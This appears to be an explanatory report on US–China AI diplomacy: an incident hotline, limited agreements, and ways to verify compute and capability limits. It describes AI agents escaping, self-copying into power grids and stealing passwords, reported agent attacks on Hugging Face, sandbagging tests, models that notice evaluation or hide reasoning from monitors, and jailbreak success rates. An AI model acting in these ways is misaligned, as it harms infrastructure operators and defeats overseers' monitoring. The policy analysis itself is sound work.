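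The scientists' proposal did at least come before the incident channel. In September 2026, two years after the Venice statement, the two governments agreed to what Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls a "communication channel for AI-related incidents". But the scientists had in mind a network of safety authorities in many countries, with shared contingency plans, while Trump and Xi agreed to a line between two governments. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line for nuclear crises since 1963, so Bessent could have thought of one for AI without the scientists. The idea can be publicly traced only to his proposal in New York, because neither he nor any Chinese official has said where it came from.

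## How would a US–China AI incident hotline and other limited agreements work?

The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September is meant to let either government warn the other about a dangerous AI system before anyone mistakes it for an attack. As of 6 December, neither government had said the channel was working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

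Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that neither side could enforce. Such measures make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by mistake.

### From the lab to the other capital

A warning would have to pass through five steps, and the governments have settled very little about any of them.

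| Step | Announced so far | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A lab notices the incident | Six American companies have promised to monitor their models | How quickly a lab must notice |
| The lab tells its government | Nothing specific to the channel | Whether every lab must report, to whom and how fast |
| Officials judge how serious it is | The channel covers AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
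| One government sends a message | The line will be direct | Who sends it, and how much detail it contains |
| The other government authenticates the message and responds | Nothing | Whether it must reply, and how it will protect secrets |

The hardest part may be getting companies to tell their government about an incident promptly. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the hotline with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement and exchange notices about arms treaties around the clock. Those notices cover the governments' own actions, so officials know what to report. But private companies build frontier AI, and some of this year's hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported themselves. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, the US government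 might have had no information to send China for days.

Existing reporting systems would not help much. California's 2025 law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* describes how labs tell one another about security flaws and threats, but the Forum is an industry body and has no part in mandatory reporting. Al-Sayed concludes that a hotline is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

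Lawmakers drafting a reporting law would have to decide who must report, whether a near miss counts, whether anyone enforces the duty, and whether people can report anonymously, which would matter to an employee whose company wanted to keep an incident quiet. These are among the seven choices in designing an incident reporting system that Wei and Heim (2025) identify in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

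The most detailed public plan for the channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met that definition, since the company contained it and the damage was small. The intrusion into Australian health statistics probably would not have either, since OpenAI found no sign that its model had reached patients' records. A lower threshold would bring earlier warnings but also more false alarms, and each message could reveal something about a lab's unreleased models. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use and want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the staff stay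 in practice.

They suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Both ends would be civilian because political disputes disrupt military contacts especially easily. The existing line between the two defense ministries would also be too slow, since calls require 48 hours' notice. But Bessent's Treasury has led the talks so far, and neither government has said which agency will take over.

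The side that receives a message also has to know that it is genuine, which is harder when the emergency is an AI agent that breaks into computers and might forge messages. Washington and Moscow protected their 1963 link with one-time tapes, strips of random code that each side delivered through its embassy and used only once. No advance in mathematics can break this encryption as long as the tapes stay secret, so it may be worth reviving after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The receiving side would still need another way to check whether a message is true, because a secure line proves only who sent it.

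### An AI agent in the power grid

Suppose an American lab is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent escapes, looks for more computing power, and uses a flaw in widely used software to copy itself into the networks of several Chinese power companies. Its task has nothing to do with electricity, but it steals passwords and gets close to the systems that control the grid.

Chinese engineers find it on the second day. They see foreign software, stolen passwords and a route to the control systems, which is also what they would see if the US military were preparing to black out Chinese cities. They trace it to American servers, which fits both explanations. China's leaders now have to decide whether to disconnect parts of the grid, accuse Washington or break into American networks in return.

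An American warning on the first day would have helped the engineers by naming the software flaw, the stolen accounts and the addresses the agent was using. It would also have been evidence of innocence, because an attacker who had secretly got into a power grid would be unlikely to reveal how. The same message would have been much less convincing on the third day, because a guilty government that had just been caught would say the same thing. Even an early warning would not prove innocence. An attacker could reveal a few break-ins to distract from others, and a working hotline would give any attacker a ready excuse. Elmgren and Koh would limit the hotline to technical facts, so the two governments would have to argue about blame elsewhere.

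Washington might know about the agent and still keep quiet. Warning Beijing would mean admitting fault, showing what an unreleased model can do, and revealing a software flaw that American spies might want to use. Officials could also hope the lab would remove the agent before anyone in China noticed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning would do the United States 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, that a Chinese accusation of a deliberate attack would do 20, and that a warning would always prevent the accusation. If there is a 2% chance that China would trace the agent to the United States on its own, silence does 0.4 units of harm on average (2% of 20), which is less than a warning does. At 5% the two are equal, and at 10% silence does 2 units of harm, twice as much as a warning. A government is therefore more likely to use the hotline if it expects the other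 side to find out anyway, and better tools for tracing rogue agents would make the hotline more useful.

The danger could be greater if a Chinese AI agent got into the American grid. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in US infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a conflict. Officials in Washington would therefore already have a reason to see the intrusion as hostile. Al-Sayed also notes that the 2022 statement of US nuclear policy suggests the US might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. And the warning would have to come from Beijing, which has often been slow to communicate in a crisis.

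### Why some hotlines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages to Moscow by Western Union. According to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline the United States and the Soviet Union set up the next year carried text, not speech, so leaders had time to read and think.

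The Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the area were only going to investigate. His message closely resembles an AI warning because it explained an alarming movement before the Soviets had to guess what it meant. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some missile launches. Ruhl would like a similar agreement for AI, which could include notice of major training runs.

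The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed and sometimes hit each other. It banned mock attacks, gave captains a common set of signals, and had naval officers meet every year to go over what had gone wrong. Each navy feared an accidental war, and officers who understood ships ran the system, which outlasted the Soviet Union. They needed no inspectors because a captain could see whether the other ship was obeying the rules, but nobody can watch an AI model that way from outside the data center.

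China and the United States have had a line between their presidents since 1998, one between their defense ministries since 2008 and one for cybercrime since 2016, but China has delayed answering or refused US calls in at least two crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

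Freeman and McFarland give three reasons for China's reluctance to use hotlines. Chinese leaders tend to think that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China. Their strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by quickly reassuring the other side. And officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

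But the defense line did work in the fall of 2020. China's military feared that Trump would order an attack before the US election, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China wanted to hear from Milley then, whereas in 2023 it had a grievance and little to learn by answering. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that Beijing would read a message telling it how to protect its own power grid. A quick reply seems less likely if Washington asked whether an agent in the American grid was Chinese.

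A text-only line would help somewhat. Freeman and McFarland like the idea of a system that lets the other side acknowledge a message without formally replying, so that a junior official could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. Regular contact would probably help too. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend standing talks modeled on the two militaries' meetings about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and each get something useful. They would also have the two sides review each incident afterward, as the American and Soviet navies did.

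### Four other limited agreements

In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so highly in global competition that it is very difficult for them "to take aggressive action together". Smaller agreements require less of them, and the table compares four that officials or experts have proposed.

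| Agreement | Shared interest | What each side must disclose | Value without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-made biological weapons | An epidemic would cross borders | Nothing for a bare promise; details of safeguards for a stronger one | Low for a bare promise |
| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | Neither wants a machine to start a war | Nothing | Fair for nuclear weapons, low for other operations |
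| Joint action against criminals and terrorists who use AI | Both countries are targets | Threats, and how attackers work | High, since each side can judge tips by their results |
| Exchange of testing methods | Both want to find dangerous abilities early | How to run a test, but not its findings | Fair, though nobody could tell whether the other side runs the tests |

A promise not to use AI for biological weapons could mean little, because it would be as hard to check as the existing ban on the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret weapons program.

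If the two governments also promised to stop others from making biological weapons with AI, each could partly check the other by testing its open-weight models. American government researchers have already tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from 2025. Standard tricks for getting around safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so testers would also need to measure what a model can do without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological labs, have to be worldwide.

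Washington and Beijing could promise to keep weapons under human control without revealing anything, but neither can see the software in the other's command centers. Each has its own reasons to keep the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover the AI systems that inform a leader's decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that such systems could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up a crisis and overwhelming leaders with information. An agreement to limit the advice leaders take from AI would address this risk, but verifying it would require both countries to open up some of their most secret systems.

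CNAS (2026) still considers military AI the most tractable subject for talks, because both countries want to avoid accidental escalation. Experts in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* would require human control over major cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. That would forbid a government from letting an AI attack a power grid on its own, but an escaped agent could carry out the same attack without any government deciding to.

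Tsinghua CISS thinks that misuse by criminals and terrorists offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Each side could act on a tip about a planned attack without trusting the other much. Elmgren and Koh report that in May Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from such groups. The two governments' September passages on AI do not mention a protocol. It would be hard to write because the most effective measure might be to stop companies from releasing the most dangerous open-weight models, which would hurt Chinese companies the most. The two governments may also disagree about which hackers are really independent of a state.

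The exchange of testing methods, which Bessent said in November that he expected, depends on separating the method from the results. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* suggests that the two countries could discuss how to organize teams that attack a model's safeguards, while keeping their specific tricks to themselves. They could also share rules for safely running laboratory studies in which people with different levels of skill try a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, so that researchers can measure how much an AI model helps them. Under the article's proposal, the two countries could also discuss filters that block harmful answers, but not methods that require access to a model's inner workings. The article attributes the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly to the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats.

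### What rivals can safely research together

Research on AI safety can also make AI more powerful. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This makes the model safer, but also more capable and useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers four risks of working with a rival. The work could advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

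Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas relatively safe for cooperation. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Verification mostly confirms what the developer already knows, so this research should do little to improve anyone's models. Inspectors could still learn about a data center's security, or one side could build a secret way to fake compliance into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them. The second area is shared protocols, such as common rules for safety plans or for reporting incidents. These would mostly put in writing what both sides already know.

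Shared computers and software looked riskier because a rival could use them to build better models. Joint evaluations of what models can do also looked riskier, because testing whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons may reveal sensitive knowledge about those weapons. All of these assessments rest on the researchers' judgment and past examples, not on experiments.

Their caution about evaluations applies less to Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, because a set of instructions for running a test safely is closer to a shared protocol than to a joint evaluation. The risk would be greater under Musk's proposal, in which American and Chinese companies would test each other's unreleased models.

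The Cold War provides an encouraging precedent for sharing safety methods with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method for detecting escaped AI agents might be similarly easy to share. A method for training models to follow instructions more reliably would be harder to share, because it would also make a rival's models more useful.

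Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident among the protocols that rivals could write together. The United States and China could therefore agree on what their hotline would cover without revealing much about their models.

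## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

Each country could probably spot a very large new data center in the other but could easily miss a small one, and nobody can tell from outside a building how capable the models inside are. Whether that is enough depends on what the two sides agree to limit. A "speed limit" could apply to the computing power that goes into one model, the number of chips a country runs, the abilities of its models, or the research it hands over to AI.

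| What the limit covers | How the other side could observe it | How a cheater could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Power meters, chip logs, rerunning parts of the training | Use better algorithms, split the run across sites, or lie about its size |
| Number of AI chips | Factory records, satellites, inspections | Smuggle chips or hide them |
| Measured capability | Tests of the model | Hide the best model, or make it score badly |
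| AI-run research | Inspectors inside the labs, records of what AI agents did | Label the research as other work, or do it at a secret site |

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would limit capability, and Amodei's waiting period would limit AI-run research. Both address the danger more directly than counting chips does. But inspectors can test only the models a lab shows them, so either limit would also need a way to find computers on which a government might be secretly training a model.

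### How large is a secret training run?

To find how many chips a run needs, divide its total operations by what one chip gets through in the time available:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which laws in California and New York begin to treat a model as frontier AI, would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the number of chips is 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000).

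Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt, and that cooling adds roughly 60%. At that rate, 29,000 chips would use about 46 megawatts (MW), as much as 39,000 average American homes. Without the cooling, they would still use about 29 MW. Either way, the data center would be a large industrial site running day and night. A cheater could try to hide it behind a big factory's electricity meter, but Parshall finds that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask even a 32 MW data center.

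The inspectors' task looks much harder once algorithms improve. Suppose the number of operations needed to train an equally good model falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Parshall assumes for current progress. Training that model would then take about 9,600 chips and 15 MW after one year, and 3,200 chips and 5 MW after two.

A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. Spread over two years, the original run would need only about 4,000 chips. At today's rate of progress, any run longer than about four and a half months would finish behind one that started later with better chips and methods. But Parshall calculates that if an agreement slowed progress in chips and algorithms, a secret run of about two years could be worthwhile.

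The choice of threshold matters just as much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement. Four of them would ban training runs above a set size, and the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest. The table applies the formula to that range, again for 100-day runs on H100s.

| Operations in the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
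| 10²⁴ (strictest ban) | 290 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 46 MW |
| 10²⁷ (loosest ban) | 290,000 | 460 MW |

Many frontier models already fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. They include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish said a 10²⁶ threshold had meant that regulation did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

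On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the model Anthropic has put off training until January will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Training the second model would need about 430,000 H100s for 100 days, which no government could easily hide. But these are an outsider's guesses, and better training methods would eventually let a smaller site train such a model.

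A limit on all of a country's chips would be more robust than a limit on individual training runs. Kaplan points out that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. A secret project that had to invent its own methods would need many more chips than the final training run alone required, though a project that copied published or stolen methods could skip most of the research.

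### Finding chips that nobody declared

A chip registry would track each AI chip from the factory to the data center. It is feasible because only a few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips reliably today, and that the parties could halt production at any factory that refused. China's own chip factories would have to accept this too.

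Existing chips are the larger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for about 35 simultaneous runs of the kind calculated above. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, most of them innocent, but inspectors could not prove that with a registry started tomorrow.

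Satellites can search for data centers. A data center with about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW, needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a fairly small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a government worked hard to hide its data centers, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

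A cheater could avoid large buildings by splitting the training among many small sites that each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. Parshall examined how inspectors might catch such a network in the United States. Even a site with 16 chips uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, 20 times as much as a home. It would stand out if it had its own meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. Utilities already find loads like this. The power company in British Columbia compared the electricity entering each neighborhood with the amount it billed there, and reduced power theft, mostly by cannabis growers, by more than 80%.

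A small site that shares a meter with a larger business is harder to detect. Parshall calculates that a cheater would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in two years, and could hide them among some 235,000 businesses large enough to mask one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within the two years. The US workplace safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, so the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

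Those estimates assume that an inspector who visits a site always recognizes what it is, that the cheater buys power from the public grid, and that the inspectors can trust the meters. The last assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a rogue company at home, but not when the government is the suspect, because American inspectors would have to trust data from Chinese utilities, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust data from American ones. Parshall's method would help Washington and Beijing enforce a deal on their own companies, but it would do less to convince each government that the other was being honest.

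### Watching the data centers that both sides know about

A cheater might not need a secret building if it could hide a training run in a declared data center meant for answering users' questions. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern. With the best evasion method they found, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more compute. In the example above, the cheater would need about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000.

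Such a meter is attractive because it doesn't read anyone's data. But it detects the kind of training that keeps chips synchronized, and reinforcement learning may be harder to recognize because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a device on a data center's network cables would store a hash of everything that passes through them. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing it. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work produces the same codes. The design is still schematic.

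Inspectors could also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors would rerun a few stretches on computers both sides trust to see whether each copy leads to the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as needing more research and development. It gives the same rating to chips that would enforce rules automatically, and cites an estimate that making them physically secure "could take several years". Cloud companies already sell chips that can certify what software they are running. The certificate protects customers from snooping by the cloud company, but it is much harder to secure against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart.

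Inspectors can visit a data center without waiting for new hardware. With permanent access, they could watch the chips, check the records and, if still unsure, insist that the operator turn the machines off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work technically, but they don't cover the legal, commercial and diplomatic objections, which are probably the main obstacle. The United States and China would each be letting a rival's inspectors into some of their most valuable laboratories.

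Whistleblowing is the one tool that could reveal both a hidden site and a false label on a known one. Parshall estimates that a network of 130 small sites would keep one or two technicians busy full time with repairs, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore combines technical checks with ways to protect whistleblowers from governments that want to silence them. It is hard to see how that protection would work inside a Chinese military program or a classified American one. An engineer who resigned from a secret state project and criticized it on X, as Jacob Coxon did with Anthropic, would risk prison.

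In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn that a very capable AI might help a cheater defeat all the electronic tools, and that it may be very difficult to build devices that could withstand this. They also list mechanisms that will be ready in time only if research on them starts early.

### Can one number show how capable a model is?

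OpenAI's candidate is perplexity. A language model reads a text and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. Here are two models reading the same two words:

- Model A gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8: (ln 2 + ln 8) ÷ 2 = 1.39, and e^1.39 ≈ 4.
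- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2: (ln 2 + ln 2) ÷ 2 = 0.69, and e^0.69 ≈ 2.

Model A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words, and model B's to a choice between two. Lower is better. Labs often quote the loss instead, which is the average before taking the exponential (1.39 for A and 0.69 for B).

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. He wanted labs to base shared limits, like those in Altman and Brockman's proposal, partly on loss, which measures a model's prediction error. In his view, most of what modern models can do comes from prediction, so loss reflects many abilities at once. It also keeps falling after models have reached the top score on ordinary tests, and a lab can measure it after pretraining,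 before the reinforcement learning that may teach the model dangerous skills.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's losses too. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures.

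| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks a lab could cheat and lose almost nothing. For example, it could change how it finishes pretraining so that the loss looks worse but the final product is just as good. To get a bad score on a test of finished models, a lab would have to damage its product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

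His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, the four recent Claude models misbehaved less as their pretrained bases got stronger, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI has found that stronger pretraining also carries a danger, because models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

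Kaplan's first objection is a convincing argument against using loss as the only measure, but a weaker one against using it to slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their abilities still improved about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading labs, a limit on how low perplexity could go would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Amodei asked for a slowdown, not a stop, so halving the speed would be a large success. Ivanov cautions that the limit might slow labs much less than this, because they would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

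Perplexity scores would also be hard to compare between Washington and Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they depend on a lab's training data and on how its model divides text into pieces, which makes different labs hard to compare. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scoring 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 0.761 doesn't mean that Fable is far ahead. Inspectors would need a shared test text that neither side had trained on, and access to each model before its reinforcement learning.

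Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). These measures fit the danger better, but he relies on outside evaluators with an employee's access to carry them out. American labs have begun to give evaluators this access. An agreement with China would also require evaluators whom Washington trusted inside labs in Beijing and Hangzhou.

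### How good does detection have to be?

Inspection can work without catching every cheater. In the simplest version of the pacing game, each side gets 3 if both pace, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races while the other paces. Suppose the other side catches a cheater early with probability *q*, and both sides race if that happens. The cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, so cheating is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, on average. Honest pacing is worth 3, so it is better than cheating when *q* is more than one third.

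The detection rate needed depends on how much a government values reaching superintelligence alone. If it valued that at 10 instead of 4, the expected payoff from cheating would be 10 − 9*q*, and inspectors would have to catch cheating more than 78% of the time. If it feared loss of control enough to value racing alone at less than 3, it would have no reason to cheat even without inspections.

Detecting cheating early is difficult. Parshall's inspections have a 95% chance of finding a network of small sites within two years. If inspectors spread their visits evenly over that time, the chance of finding it is only about 31% in the first three months, just short of one third, and about 53% in the first six. A cheater caught late also keeps some of its lead. If that lead made being caught worth 2 instead of 1, cheating would be worth 4 − 2*q*, and *q* would have to exceed one half to deter it.

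The game also leaves out false alarms. Suppose two honest countries face a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation ends the agreement and starts a race. Pacing is then worth 2.6 instead of 3, and *q* has to exceed about 47%. Inspectors who flagged every building with a large chiller, including hospitals, might catch more cheats, but the false alarms might make the agreement less worth keeping.

Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee a response. A government that learned of a hidden data center from a spy might stay silent to protect the spy, or spend months arguing with its rival over what the building was for. The rival could keep training AI models in the meantime.

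## What stops Washington and Beijing from going further?

Trump and Xi could remove some obstacles to a stronger AI agreement by changing their minds. Trump largely decides which chips American companies may sell to China, and Xi could tell Chinese labs to admit foreign testers. Other obstacles would take years to clear even if both men wanted a deal, because they involve laws, trust or tests that do not exist yet.

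| Obstacle | What a leader could decide now | What would take years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Trump could put them on the agenda | Convincing China that a later president will not bring them back |
| The American lead | Both could accept terms that share the cost of slowing down | Measuring the lead well enough to know who gives up what |
| Copied and open-weight models | Xi could stop the release of the most dangerous ones | Safeguards that users cannot remove |
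| Politics at home | Trump could drop his opposition to limits | A US law or treaty that outlasts him |
| Trade and Taiwan | Both could move AI into separate talks | Settling the disputes themselves |
| The subject of the talks | Both could agree on definitions | Tests that both sides trust |

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

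The rule measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. A Chinese company could not get around the limit by renting from several data centers that work together as one, because the rule adds up their computing power.

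Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China. Sales to qualifying American buyers are exempt.

Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls as part of a larger effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models. So Washington is already trying to slow AI development, but only in China and without China's consent.

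Trump also loosened the controls in late 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a good but not top-of-the-line chip. Bessent said in November that it was still the best chip China could buy with a license, but that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne. He attributed this to China wanting to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Chinese companies that could rent newer chips abroad also had less reason to buy H200s, so orders may pick up under the new rule. If they don't, Washington will have to offer something better than the H200 to get a concession.

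Washington has so far offered no changes to its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has asked for such changes more consistently than for anything else, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said officials had kept the controls out of the September talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

### Do the controls buy time or destroy trust?

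Amodei wants the democracies to slow down on their own by no more than the American lead, so his case for the chip controls depends on how long that lead is. If it is only a few months, as most public estimates suggest, it is too short for the extra year or two of safety research he hopes for. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that China's labs have world-class researchers and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. According to The Decoder, the company expects the lead would be 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. That would give Amodei the time he wants for safety research without Beijing's help.

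Chip controls could also give Washington leverage in negotiations, because it could offer to lift them. But Amodei wants to keep the controls even while seeking a deal, so China could not get the chips by agreeing to slow down. Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, would threaten trade restrictions to bring China to a mutual deal. That threat gives Beijing a reason to make concessions only if it believes they would spare it the restrictions.

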